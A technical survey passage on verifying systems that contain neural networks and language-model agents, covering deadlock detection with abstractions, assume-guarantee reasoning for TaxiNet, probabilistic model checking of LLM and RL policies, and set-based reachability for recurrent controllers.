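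This proof doesn't depend on the network's size, weights or memory, so it also covers agents for which reachability is undecidable. This is possible because the method doesn't always give an answer. A bad marking in the model may be a false alarm, reached only through a sequence of outputs the network would never produce.

Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu (2013), in *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification*, use two abstractions to bound a component from both sides. The "may" abstraction is an over-approximation. The "must" abstraction contains only behavior that the component is certain to have:

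behaviors of must ⊆ behaviors of the component ⊆ behaviors of may

The component is safe if the may abstraction has no error, and it has a real error if the must abstraction has one. If only the may abstraction has an error, the result is inconclusive, because that abstraction can include behavior the component doesn't have. For the same reason, a path to a goal in an over-approximation doesn't show that the real agents can reach the goal.

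### A deadlock that the simpler model hides

The repaired lock example, in which both agents take r1 first, can deadlock again if TakeSecond has a guard that some drafts fail. Suppose this guard is N(draft) > 0, where the network N scores the draft an agent writes when it takes r1.

An analyst who can't include N in the net might drop the guard and the drafts. The resulting model is an over-approximation, since every firing of the real system has a counterpart in it. The model has no deadlock, but the real system can deadlock after a single firing, in which A takes r1 and writes a draft that scores −1.

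Freedom from deadlock is a safety property, but the third condition of the proof fails here. The real state "A holds r1 and its draft scores −1" is dead, but α maps it to the marking "A holds r1", which isn't dead because it also represents states in which the draft has a positive score and A can continue.

Stopping has to be modeled as a separate transition, Stops, which moves an agent that holds r1 to a new place, Stopped, without returning the lock. The model then has seven markings, and the two in which an agent has stopped are deadlocks. Replacing the guard with a free true-or-false variable would not produce these deadlocks. Nothing would happen when the value is false, but the checker would also fire TakeSecond with the value true, so a marking in which an agent holds r1 would still have a successor.

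| Model of the repaired example | Markings | Arcs | Deadlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard dropped | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| "Stops" outcome added | 7 | 8 | 2 |
| "Stops" followed by a timeout | 7 | 10 | 0 |

The drawback is false alarms. If N scores every possible draft above zero, the real system never deadlocks, but the model with Stops still has the same two deadlocks.

A designer can remove the deadlocks without analyzing N by adding a timeout that takes r1 away from a stopped agent and makes the agent idle again. The real system needs the timeout too, and a timeout can't distinguish an agent that has stopped from one that is slow. A slow agent may lose the lock and still edit the file while the other agent is editing it. To rule this out, the file system must reject late edits, and the model must include them.

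### Deadlock checks that work on abstractions

*Automated, Compositional and Iterative Deadlock Detection* (Chaki, Clarke and colleagues, 2004) gives a general solution based on refusals. A state refuses an action if it has no transition for that action, and a deadlock is a reachable state that refuses every action. When an ordinary abstraction merges several states into one, the merged state refuses only the actions that all its members refuse. The paper's abstraction instead lets the merged state refuse every action that at least one member refuses.

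In the lock example, the marking "A holds r1" merges drafts with positive scores and drafts without. With a positive score, the system refuses every action except A taking r2. With any other score, it refuses that action too. The merged marking combines these refusals, so it refuses every action and counts as a possible deadlock. Chaki and colleagues prove that if the abstract system has no such possible deadlock, the real system has no deadlock.

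Their method starts with a very coarse abstraction of each component. If it finds a possible deadlock, it checks whether each real component can follow the same actions and reach the same refusals. If one can't, the alarm is false, and the method splits a merged state of that component and tries again. The loop always ends because each component has finitely many states.

On a system with six readers, six writers and a controller, this method took 12.6 seconds, while a version without these abstractions took 257. It also verified about 1,500 lines of a robot maker's communication code, on which the other version timed out. But on a system of ten dining philosophers that can deadlock, it took 755 seconds and the other version took 88, because the other version could stop at the first deadlock it found.

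Checking the alarm is the difficult step for a neural agent. The analyst has to find out whether some reachable context actually makes the network stop at that point, the question the abstraction was meant to avoid.

Like checks, repairs that work on an abstract model can fail on the real system. In *Algorithms for Synthesizing Priorities in Component-based Systems*, Cheng, Bensalem and colleagues (2011) generate priority rules that prevent deadlocks. They warn that with some abstractions, rules that prevent deadlocks in the abstract system don't prevent them in the real one.

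Some methods look for circular waiting instead of dead markings. *A framework for deadlock detection in core ABS* (2015) proves that if a program in the modeling language ABS can deadlock, its abstract model has a cycle. *A Compositional Deadlock Detector for Android Java* treats a program's branches as free choices and records which locks a thread holds whenever it takes another. In the original lock example, these records would show the deadlock, because A takes r2 while holding r1 and B takes r1 while holding r2. However, the method assumes that locks are balanced, meaning that a thread releases every lock it takes, and an agent that stops while holding r1 violates this assumption.

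### Asking what the network must guarantee

A free choice produces false alarms because it assumes nothing about the network. Assume-guarantee reasoning looks for the least that the analyst has to assume. The notation ⟨A, M, P⟩ means that any system that contains component M and satisfies assumption A also has property P. The basic rule combines two such statements:

If ⟨A, M₁, P⟩ and ⟨true, M₂, A⟩, then ⟨true, M₁ ∥ M₂, P⟩.

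M₁ is the conventional part of the system, M₂ is the part with the network, and M₁ ∥ M₂ is the two running together. The first statement concerns only M₁, so ordinary exploration can check it. The second requires M₂ to satisfy A without any further assumption. The best choice for A is the weakest assumption, which is true of exactly those components that make the whole system satisfy P. In the lock example without a timeout, the weakest assumption is that N gives a score above zero to every draft that an agent can write when it takes r1.

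*Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018) proposed this approach for systems with neural networks. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) then computed weakest assumptions for TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that keeps an airplane on the center line of a taxiway. A 24-layer network estimates the plane's position and heading from a camera image, and a controller steers left, right or straight ahead. The plane must stay within 8 meters of the center line and never turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

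In the smallest model, the plane has three possible positions (left, center, right) and three headings. With perfect estimates, the model is safe. The method then lets the network estimate anything and works out which sequences of estimates are safe:

1. Combine the controller with a model of the plane's motion, and mark every violation as an error.
2. Hide all events except those that the network can see or produce.
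3. Work backward from the errors, and also mark each state from which the network can no longer prevent one.
4. Merge the states that the same sequence of visible events can lead to. If one of them is an error, the merged state is an error too.
5. Delete the errors. The remaining graph is the weakest assumption.

The controller and the plane together have 99 states. If the assumption is stated only in terms of the network's estimates, it has seven states. In a finer model with 303 possible estimates, the controller and the plane have 92,709 states and the assumption has 301, and the computation took 82 seconds on a laptop.

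The assumption allows harmless mistakes. If the plane is on the right and heading further right, the network may give any of three estimates, even though two are wrong, because the controller turns left in response to all three.

Păsăreanu and colleagues call it infeasible to prove that the network satisfies the assumption. A color image of 1,000 by 600 pixels has 256^1,800,000 possible values, and a proof would also need a mathematical model of the camera, the weather and the light. Numerical methods that track whole sets of states can provide proofs for some smaller networks. Testing is easier, since the network's estimate for each labeled image can be checked against the tolerated ones, but passing such tests doesn't prove anything about other images. Boeing uses the conditions to help write requirements for the network.

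A monitor can enforce the assumption while the plane is moving by comparing the network's estimates with the graph and aborting as soon as they leave it. The monitor doesn't have access to the plane's true position, so it has to be stricter than an assumption that refers to that position. In some systems, no sequence of estimates is safe enough, so a monitor of this kind would permit none.

A check confirmed that the model cannot violate either safety rule when it includes the monitor. But the monitor prevents unsafe states by moving the model to an abort state that it cannot leave. Păsăreanu and colleagues used 11,108 images to estimate how often this would happen. The probability of an abort approaches 1 as the plane keeps taxiing, although it rises much more slowly with a more accurate version of the network. The guarantee is therefore useful only if stopping is safe and someone can restart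 the system.

A list of permitted action sequences isn't enough to prove freedom from deadlock. *Assume-Guarantee Reasoning for Deadlock* (Chaki and Sinha, 2006) uses assumptions that also record which actions a component may refuse after each sequence. For a language-model agent, such an assumption might be "after it receives a lock, the agent never refuses both to continue and to release it". A monitor that only blocks actions can't enforce this, because the agent violates it by doing nothing. The system needs a timeout or another component that acts in the agent's place.

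### Measured probabilities instead of a free choice

A free choice treats a mistake the network makes once in a million images the same as one it makes in half of them. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) replace the free choice with measured frequencies in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*. For each true state of the plane, they count how often TaxiNet gives each estimate. If it gives estimate y in 90 of 100 images taken in state s, the model moves from s to y with probability 0.9. Together with the controller and the plane's motion, these probabilities form a Markov chain, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current one.

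Watson and colleagues found that the result depends heavily on the light. TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images and 53.87% of dark ones. For a plane that starts centered and straight with at least 90% probability, they calculated the worst-case probability of leaving the safe range within 40 steps:

| Images used | Probability of an error |
|---|---|
| Bright only | 3.0% |
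| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark only | 55.1% |
| All images pooled | 30.7% |

Pooling the images would have overestimated the risk in daylight tenfold and greatly underestimated it in the dark. For longer routes, Watson and colleagues prove that if each segment has an error probability of at most ε from suitable starting conditions, and each segment preserves those conditions, then the error probability over k segments is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. With ε = 0.03, the bound reaches 26% after ten segments.

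These models are not over-approximations, because they give probability zero to any mistake that doesn't occur in the images. The chain also draws a new estimate at every step, as if successive images were unrelated. But a shadow that misleads the network in one image will probably be in the next one too, and several identical mistakes in a row are more dangerous than the same number spread out. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) therefore adds a separate step that tests whether a guarantee calculated from sample runs still holds in the environment where the system operates.

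Similar models exist for text. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) describes how to build a Markov chain from the probabilities a network assigns to each next token. The method drops unlikely continuations, with a proven bound on the resulting error. *ProbGuard* (2025) models a language-model agent as a Markov chain in which each state is a combination of truth values for a few chosen statements about the agent's situation. A monitor uses the chain to estimate the risk of trouble ahead. Situations in which all these statements have the same truth values count as one state, even if the agent would act differently in them.

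### What a proof can say about the world

Some researchers want to prove far more than that agents won't block one another. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that the only path to guaranteed control of highly capable AI is to build systems that provably meet human requirements. In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed the "guaranteed safe AI" program, which divides this task into three parts: a world model that describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification within the world model.

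Tegmark and Omohundro's best argument is that such a proof doesn't require anyone to understand the network. They point out that an AI system's computations endanger people only if they lead to harmful actions. Guardrails can therefore apply to the actions, and even a system that nobody understands can be required to supply a safety proof for each action it recommends. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one. They expected AI to make finding proofs routine as well, and AI has since become far better at it, so the effort of finding proofs is a weaker objection than it was in 2023.

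The stronger objection is that nobody can prove the world model or the specification correct. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) collects earlier doubts of this kind, including the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's point that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physics changes. In TaxiNet, a more ordinary example, a probability calculated from bright images is correct for the model but badly wrong at dusk, and no further calculation within that model would reveal the mistake.

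The specification can also be wrong. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies and call specification the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. If a verifier used one of the other translations, even a rigorous proof would be about the wrong requirement.

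A world model doesn't have to be exact, because it can also be an over-approximation. The TaxiNet monitor works for any camera and any light because it requires no assumptions about images. But it relies on a model of how the plane moves, and a plane that skids on ice may not move that way. An analyst can allow for skidding too, but each such addition produces more false alarms, and with enough of them, no controller passes the check.

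This objection is weaker for software that the designers control. A lock manager is a program, and "two agents never hold r1 at the same time" is a statement about its variables, so the model can match the program almost exactly. The objection is much stronger when the property concerns harm to people. The work on TaxiNet shows how hard it is to model even one camera on one taxiway, though Tegmark and Omohundro maintain that social systems, too, can be modeled precisely enough for guardrails.

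## Experiments that enumerate the states a neural policy reaches

An abstraction leaves the network out of the model. If the agent's environment has only a few thousand states, an analyst can instead include the network and run it at each state the analysis reaches to get the agent's action. This requires no knowledge of the weights and works the same way for a network with 100 neurons or 100 billion, although the larger network takes longer to run.

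### The network inside the exploration loop

The analyst models the environment as a Markov decision process, which specifies the states, the actions available in each, and the probability of each next state after each action. The exploration uses a store and a queue, as for a Petri net, but each time the computer takes a state s out of the queue, it runs the network on s to get an action a. It then adds every state that can follow s under a, with its probability, and ignores all other actions.

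The result is a Markov chain, because the network has made all the choices and only chance remains. A second program then calculates the probability p(s) of ever reaching a bad state from s. It sets p(s) to 1 for bad states and to 0 for states that can't lead to one, and solves these equations for the rest:

p(s) = Σ P(s, s′) · p(s′)

The sum covers all successors s′ of s, and P(s, s′) is the probability of moving there.

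*COOL-MC* (2022) presents a tool that combines this kind of check with reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards by trial and error. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) applies the tool to medical decisions and notes that its main advantage is that it never has to build the full environment.

### Language models as policies

Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, put a language model in the loop. Their policy has three parts:

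π(s) = O(f(I(s)))

The encoder I turns a state into a prompt, the language model f replies, and the parser O turns the reply into an action. If the reply contains no valid action, the parser can use a default. With fixed random seeds, the model gives the same reply to the same prompt. A program called Storm checks the finished chain, so the result applies to the model, encoder and parser together.

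They tested five open models in three small environments:

- On the frozen lake, a grid of four by four cells, an agent has to cross slippery ice to a goal without falling into one of four holes. It moves in the intended direction a third of the time and otherwise slips to one side.
- A taxi must not run out of fuel.
- A stock trader must not lose all money and stocks.

The table gives the probability of failure, the number of states reached and the total time. The last row shows the results for networks trained for each task by reinforcement learning.

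| Policy | Taxi out of fuel | Agent in the water | Trader bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 (6 states, 34 s) | 0.98 (17 states, 15,276 s) | no result after 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 (11 states, 13 s) | 0.97 (17 states, 13 s) | 0.15 (691 states, 678 s) |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 1 (11 states, 7 s) | 0.96 (17 states, 3 s) | 0 (48 states, 10 s) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 (11 states, 21 s) | 0.96 (17 states, 14 s) | 0 (94 states, 133 s) |
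| Mistral 7B | 1 (11 states, 5 s) | 0 (4 states, 0.5 s) | 0 (48 states, 8 s) |
| Trained network | 0 (252 states, 5 s) | 0.18 (14 states, under 1 s) | 0 (130 states, under 1 s) |

Mistral's perfect score on the lake is misleading because the agent never leaves the top row, so it can't reach the goal in the opposite corner. Its chain has four states and ten transitions, and the only risk-free behavior on this map that fits those numbers is answering UP in every cell of the top row. The agent pushes against the edge of the grid and slips left and right, but never falls in. The trained network has a 0.18 risk of falling in because it tries to cross. A safety result is therefore weak evidence of usefulness unless the analyst also calculates the probability of reaching the goal.

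The taxi results have a similar weakness. The prompt gives the taxi's position and fuel and the location of the gas station, but it omits passengers and allows only the four directions as actions. Each state in these chains has a single successor, so the two language models that never ran out of fuel must have ended up repeating the same few states, while the trained network's chain has 252 states.

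Nearly all the time was spent waiting for the language models. DeepSeek-R1 was the smallest of the five but took about 15 minutes per state on the lake, probably because it writes out its reasoning before it answers. The models were chosen to run on one ordinary computer and were small even for 2025, so their failure rates don't indicate how current models would perform. The experiment does show that the method works on a language model without analyzing its weights.

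### Networks that a language model writes

Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, moved the language model out of the loop. It receives the environment model, the requirement and the shape of a small network, and writes every weight of that network as a number. This is possible because a few neurons can express a rule exactly. For a whole number x, such as the fuel level, two neurons test whether x is at least c:

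ReLU(x − c + 1) − ReLU(x − c) = 1 if x ≥ c, and 0 otherwise

Storm then checks the written network. If the network violates the requirement, the language model receives the calculated probability and some of the network's decisions, then edits the weights.

Gross tested two larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, on the frozen lake, a taxi that has to complete two jobs, and the stock market. In all 18 runs, the first network the model produced reached the best probability any policy can achieve, which on the lake is a 0.822 chance of reaching the goal. The environments in these runs were also larger, with up to 14,551 states.

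The most instructive runs used a stricter requirement, that the taxi must complete both jobs and never carry a passenger with less than four units of fuel. One network met this requirement with probability 1, although it chose an optimal action in only 37.9% of all states. After the language model corrected the network using a list of optimal actions, accuracy rose to 98.4%, but the probability of meeting the requirement fell to 0. One more round of feedback from Storm restored the probability to 1. Accuracy is a poor guide because it gives every state the same weight, including those the taxi never reaches, while a single wrong action on the taxi's route can make every run fail. For a related reason, Gross and Spieker (2026) warn in *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* that a language model that names the best action in test states may still fail to reach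 the goal when it has to act.

Gross also gave a third job to the six networks written for two jobs. Four completed it with certainty and two never did. The earlier check couldn't have revealed this because its runs ended after the second job.

For certification, the main benefit is that a written network stays the same. Anyone can repeat the check on the finished weights, whereas the language models ran on a cloud service that might answer the same prompt differently the next day. The network also takes little compute to run because it has at most two layers of 32 neurons. However, it can only handle tasks whose input is a short list of numbers, and not, for example, a document.

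### Sampled actions

Language models usually sample their replies, so following one action per state is not enough. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, follow every action that has a probability above zero:

P(s, s′) = Σ π(a | s) · T(s, a, s′)

The sum covers all actions a. π(a | s) is the probability that the network chooses a, and T(s, a, s′) is the probability that a then leads to s′. If the network chooses UP with probability 0.3 and UP leads to s′ with probability 0.2, UP adds 0.06 to the sum.

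In a game where a climber has to avoid falling objects, following only the most likely actions gave 8,192 states and a collision probability of 0, while allowing all possible actions gave 40,960 states and a collision probability of 1. The query has no time limit, so even a tiny risk at each step can add up to certainty.

In all of these tests, the sampled policy reached as many states as the full environment has, so including the network in the analysis no longer reduced the number of states. The result was still more informative. In a game where a chicken crosses a road, analyzing the full model shows only that some policy always gets across, while including the network shows that the trained policy succeeds 70% of the time.

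Gross and Spieker's networks output a probability for each action. A language model outputs probabilities for fragments of text, so the probability of an action is the sum of the probabilities of all replies that the parser would translate into that action. Computing this sum is practical for one-word replies but not for a model that first writes a page of reasoning. The software that Gross and colleagues used didn't give access to the model's probabilities. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that these probabilities also differ between runs of the same model, mostly where they lie between 0.2 and 0.8.

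### Several agents taking turns

*Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking* (Gross, 2025) extends the loop to several networks by adding a state variable that records which agent's turn it is. At each state, the computer runs only that agent's network.

One test was a game in which each agent chooses between two gambling machines. Exploring the full environment worked for up to 23 agents, with 100,663,296 states, but ran out of memory at 24. When neural networks chose the actions, a game with 100 agents had only 100 states and 100 transitions, and exploring it took 296 seconds. This is a very favorable case, because the states form a single run without branches.

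Random outcomes make enumerating the states much harder, even with two agents. In a Pokémon battle, where attacks can fail and damage varies, the loop reached 6,720 states when both sides started with 20 hit points. For a full battle, which starts with 100 hit points, it had not finished after 24 hours. In a third game, three agents collected coins on a small grid, and the computed probability that two of them would collide was 36%.

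These agents move in a fixed order, and each sees the complete state. Agents that work at their own pace can act in many different orders, and the exploration would have to cover them all.

### Three conditions for an exact result

Apart from small numerical errors, the calculated probability is exact if the environment is finite, the agent has no memory, and the network always gives the same output for the same input.

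**A finite environment.** The exploration finishes only if the number of reachable states is finite. If the taxi's state included an odometer, the taxi could drive in the same circle forever, but every lap would add new states and the queue would never be empty. If a drone's position is a real number, a random gust of wind can move it to infinitely many positions in a single step. A partial exploration may still find a bad state, but it can't rule one out.

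Enumerating states this way assumes that the policy has no memory. Suppose a reviewer agent remembers earlier rounds and, after rejecting a document twice, approves it on the third attempt even though the writer hasn't changed it. The state "document waiting for review" is the same each time, so the computer queries the reviewer only once. It records "reject", draws an arc back to the writer, and wrongly concludes that the document is never approved.

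The state therefore has to include the agent's memory. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), for instance, defines the state of a language-model agent as the history of its interactions. If an agent can make four different observations at each step, there are 4²⁰ possible histories after 20 steps, or about 1.1 trillion. Asking the model for its next action after each one would take about 35,000 years at one call per second. An environment with little randomness may have far fewer histories to check, because only those that can occur count. The designer can also limit the memory. The reviewer needs only a counter, and an agent that sees only its last two observations has 16 possible histories at any time.

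**Reproducible output.** Setting a language model to always choose the most likely token (temperature 0) should make its output reproducible, but often doesn't. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a 2025 test in which a model answered the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature 0 and produced 80 different texts. The texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". The server processes several users' requests together, and how many it processes at once affects the order in which it adds numbers. The order changes the rounding, which occasionally changes which token is most likely. When the lab used software that always adds in the same order, all 1,000 texts were identical. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a fixed seed controls only the random sampling of tokens, not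 these differences in arithmetic.

Even rare deviations can invalidate a result. Suppose the agent in the top row of the frozen lake answers UP 992 times out of 1,000 and RIGHT the other eight times. The check would probably record UP in all four cells and report no risk. But an agent that moves right can slip downward, so the real agent eventually leaves the row and lands in a hole or in a cell that the check never explored.

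A designer can avoid this problem by saving the model's actions in a table. The check has already run the model in every reachable state, so the finished system can look up the recorded action instead of running the model again. For the stock trader with 691 states, the table would have at most 691 entries.

### Running the loop from a colored net

The same loop could run in CPN-Py, the library by Berti and van der Aalst, with an arc expression that calls a language model. In the lock example, the place Free would hold a single token with the list F of free locks. A new transition, Decide, would take an idle agent x, read F and put the token (x, choose(x, F)) in a place called Wants. The function choose would write a prompt, call the model, extract the name of a lock from the reply, and save the answer for reuse if the same prompt recurs. When that lock is free, TakeFirst would give it to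 the agent.

F has only four possible values, so two agents require at most eight calls to the model, however many markings the net has. The exploration still tries every order in which the agents can act. It might find that both agents choose r1 when both locks are free, but that B chooses r2 when A already holds r1, which looks sensible but leads to the deadlock. If the net left the choice of lock free, the exploration would find this deadlock for any pair of agents. With this net, it finds the deadlock only if these two agents can cause it.

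*GymPN* (Lo Bianco, Dijkman and van Jaarsveld, 2025) already connects a neural network to a Petri net in a similar way. The network takes the marking as input and chooses which transition fires and with which tokens, for instance to assign employees to tasks. However, *GymPN* uses the Petri net for training and simulation, which follow one run at a time.

The function must not return random results. A CPN Tools user built a net that generated a random number when a transition fired. The state space contained only one of the possible numbers, and it contained a different one after the user renamed the transition and regenerated the state space. A developer replied that this was intended, because random functions don't work with the state-space tools. A language model that samples its replies would cause the same error, so the net would need a free variable instead.

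## Experiments that track sets of states instead of single states

When a drone's position is a real number, a computer can't enumerate every state, but it can work with regions, such as "10 to 11 meters from the wall, moving at 1 to 2 meters per second". From each region, it calculates another containing every state the system could be in one step later. If the new region contains no bad states, none of the infinitely many states in the first region can lead to a bad state in one step. The calculated region usually also includes states the system can't reach, so most of these methods are over-approximations and can raise false alarms.

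### Dividing the space into cells

The method closest to ordinary state-space analysis divides the continuous space into finitely many cells and treats each cell as one state. A network may output different actions at different points in the same cell, so the analysis requires a list of all the actions it could output there. A neural network verification tool, which calculates limits on a network's outputs over a bounded set of inputs, can supply this list. The graph has an arc from one cell to another if at least one point in the first can move into the second under at least one listed action.

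Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, applied this to a system that warns pilots of collisions. Its networks read the relative altitude of two aircraft, their vertical speeds and the time until they come close horizontally. They choose one of nine advisories, such as "do not climb". The risk calculation resembles the one for enumerated states, but it assumes the worst in two places:

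P(c) = max over a in A(c) of Σ pᵢ · max over c′ in Cᵢ of P(c′)

A(c) is the set of actions possible in cell c, pᵢ is the probability of outcome i, and Cᵢ is the set of cells that outcome i could lead to. If those cells have estimated risks from 0.03 to 0.13, the formula uses 0.13. The result is therefore an upper bound on the probability of a collision if the model of the aircraft's motion is correct.

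Cells with several possible actions make this bound loose. Katz and colleagues therefore start with one large cell and split only the cells where the network could output more than one action. Their fastest version first runs the network at a cell's corners, which often shows, without a call to the verification tool, that the cell must be split. It processed the whole space in 656 seconds, compared with an estimated 16,000 for a uniform grid of the smallest cells. This saves time because the networks output the same advice over large regions.

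In the worst case, the number of cells still grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With ten cells per dimension, an agent with six state variables (three for position and three for velocity) has a million cells, and two such agents together have 10¹². A recurrent agent also has memory, and a hidden vector of 256 numbers has 2²⁵⁶ cells, or about 10⁷⁷, even with only two cells per number. Katz and colleagues write that their method won't scale well to inputs such as images.

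One way around the problem with images is to add a second network that generates them. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) does this for a version of TaxiNet, the taxiing system from the work on assumptions. The second network turns the plane's position and heading, plus two numbers for random variation, into a grayscale image of 8 by 16 pixels, which the first network then reads. Together, the networks have seven layers, and the plane's state is just two numbers. Dividing the range of each into 128 intervals gives 16,384 cells, which a computer can explore like the markings of a Petri net. Any proof covers only the images that the second network can generate, so it doesn't show what happens with a real camera in unusual light.

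The table shows the share of cells from which the analysis could guarantee that the plane stays on the runway:

| Steering corrections per second | Share of cells with a guarantee |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 89% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 100 | 0% |
| Continuous | 84% |

More frequent corrections normally improve steering, but here they remove the guarantee because each step adds a little over-approximation, which accumulates quickly at 100 steps per second. A low share in such a table can therefore be due more to the analysis than to the plane's behavior.

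The 84% figure for continuous steering comes from a different technique and is promising but not yet proven. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues replaced the network around each cell with a linear formula and a margin of error. They then used two leading verification tools to check that the network stays within the margin. For about 80% of the cells, the tools could neither confirm nor refute this, and in a few other cells the network exceeded the margin by about 5%. Widening all margins by 10% lowered the verifiable share only slightly, to 83%, but the tools' results were similar.

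### Pushing boxes through the loop

A grid covers the entire space, including parts the system never visits. The alternative is to start with a box around the initial states and track how it moves. At each step, the computer calculates bounds on the network's outputs for all states in the box, then a new box that contains every state the system could reach next with outputs within those bounds.

In *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020) did this for another collision-avoidance system, in which one of 45 networks picks a turn command each second. They tracked pairs, each made up of a box of states and a command. If different points in a box could lead to different commands, the pair had several successors, so the number of pairs could grow exponentially. To prevent this, the program merged the closest boxes with the same command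 whenever it had more than five pairs.

The other aircraft first appears 8,000 feet away and flies straight on at constant speed. Clavière and colleagues divided the possible starting positions into 629 arcs and the headings into 316 ranges, which gives 198,764 starting boxes. If the analysis couldn't prove a box safe, they split it into eight smaller ones, at most twice. After about 12 days, they had proved that 90.3% of the starting states never lead to a collision. The remaining 9.7% may be dangerous or may be false alarms. Clavière and colleagues suggest switching to a more robust controller when an encounter begins in one of those states.

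Boxes lose information about how the variables relate to one another. Suppose the system rotates a square of states by 45 degrees at each step. The smallest upright box around the rotated square is √2 times as wide as the original square. Rotating that box and enclosing it again multiplies the width by √2 again. After eight steps, the real square is back where it began, but the box is 16 times as wide. This growth is called the wrapping effect.

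*POLAR-Express* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) reduces it by keeping a formula instead of a box. It describes each state variable as a polynomial in the initial state plus a small error interval, and passes these descriptions through the network layer by layer. In the rotation example, the formula after eight steps would return the initial state. However, polynomials with many variables take a lot of computation. The test systems had at most 12 state variables, and all the networks were feedforward, which means they keep no hidden state between steps.

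### A recurrent network that boxes can't check

Agents with memory add the hidden state to the region. Hosseini and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a very small recurrent network. At each step it receives two new inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and updates a stored number z that starts at 0:

- y₁ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
- y₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
- zₜ = ReLU(y₁ − y₂ + zₜ₋₁)

The requirement is that z is at most 2 after three steps. Bounding each variable separately gives a range of 0 to 1 for y₁ and 0 to 2 for y₂. The difference y₁ − y₂ can then be as high as 1, so z might grow by 1 at every step:

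| Step | Range of z according to boxes | True value of z |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 to 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 to 3 | 0 |

Boxes prove the limit for step 2 but fail at step 3 because they combine the highest y₁ with the lowest y₂, which cannot occur together. For y₁ to be 1, x₂ must be 1 and x₁ must be 0, but then y₂ is also 1. The difference y₁ − y₂ is −2x₁ if x₂ is at least x₁, and −(x₁ + x₂) otherwise. It is never positive, so z stays at 0.

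An exact method has to remember that y₁ and y₂ depend on the same inputs. Mixed-integer linear programming does this by putting the linear inequalities for the whole run in one list, as in the proof that bounded requirements are decidable. A neuron y = ReLU(v), where v lies between a negative number L and a positive number U, becomes four inequalities with a variable δ that is either 0 or 1:

y ≥ v,  y ≥ 0,  y ≤ U · δ,  y ≤ v − L · (1 − δ)

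The inequalities force y to equal v if δ is 1 and to equal 0 if δ is 0. A solver that looks for the largest z₃ satisfying the inequalities for all three steps finds 0.

The exact problem is difficult because the δ variables have many possible combinations. The small network has three neurons, so three steps need nine δ variables, with up to 512 combinations. Boxes can reduce this number even when they can't prove the requirement. In this example, they show that x₁ + x₂ is never negative, so y₂ always equals x₁ + x₂ and needs no δ. This leaves six δ variables and 64 combinations. The program by Hosseini and colleagues tries boxes first and, if the boxes can't prove the requirement, uses the bounds from them to simplify the exact problem.

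They tested it on a simulated moon lander in gusty wind, controlled by a network with two recurrent layers of 32 units each. The requirement was that the lander's tilt is below 6, 9 or 18 degrees after a given number of steps. The table compares the times for the three angles with those of two earlier methods:

| Steps | Unrolling into a larger network | Exact constraints alone | Boxes and exact constraints |
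|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22–25 s | 6–7 s | up to 0.1 s |
| 5 | 7,972–8,649 s | 78–84 s | 50–56 s |
| 10 | no result | 1,392–2,241 s | 396–553 s |

The gain over exact constraints alone is about fourfold at step 10, less than the order of magnitude Hosseini and colleagues mention for longer runs. Ten steps are a fifth of a second of flight in the standard version of this game, so even a ten-minute computation covers very little of a landing.

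### Sets that the system never leaves

To prove that a requirement always holds, the analyst needs an invariant, as with ordinary Petri nets. In the small recurrent network, the set of states with z = 0 is an invariant. Exact constraints for a single step are enough to confirm this, and the limit of 2 then holds at every later step. Boxes can't confirm it, because the box computed after one step includes states with z = 1.

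Hosseini and colleagues search for invariants in two ways. One search starts with the initial states and keeps adding their successors until a step produces nothing new, just as state-space exploration continues until the queue is empty. The other starts with all conceivable states and calculates which states are possible after one step, after two, and so on. If all the possible states eventually satisfy the requirement, the computer only has to check the first few steps from the real initial states.

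They used both searches on a cart that must balance a pole by moving left and right. The pole's angle had to stay within a limit of 4.5, 6, 9 or 18 degrees forever, and the cart had to stay near the center. A policy with two layers of 16 units met all four limits, and each proof took less than 12 seconds. A policy with one layer of 16 units failed all four, and the program showed each failure in under three seconds.

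The policy with a single layer of 32 units was much harder to verify. The program found an invariant for the 4.5-degree limit in 41 seconds, but the check took more than two hours for 9 degrees and timed out at 10,000 seconds for 6 and 18 degrees. Those three checks were unnecessary, since a pole that never passes 4.5 degrees also stays within the larger limits. The results apply only to a piecewise-linear approximation of the cart's physics.

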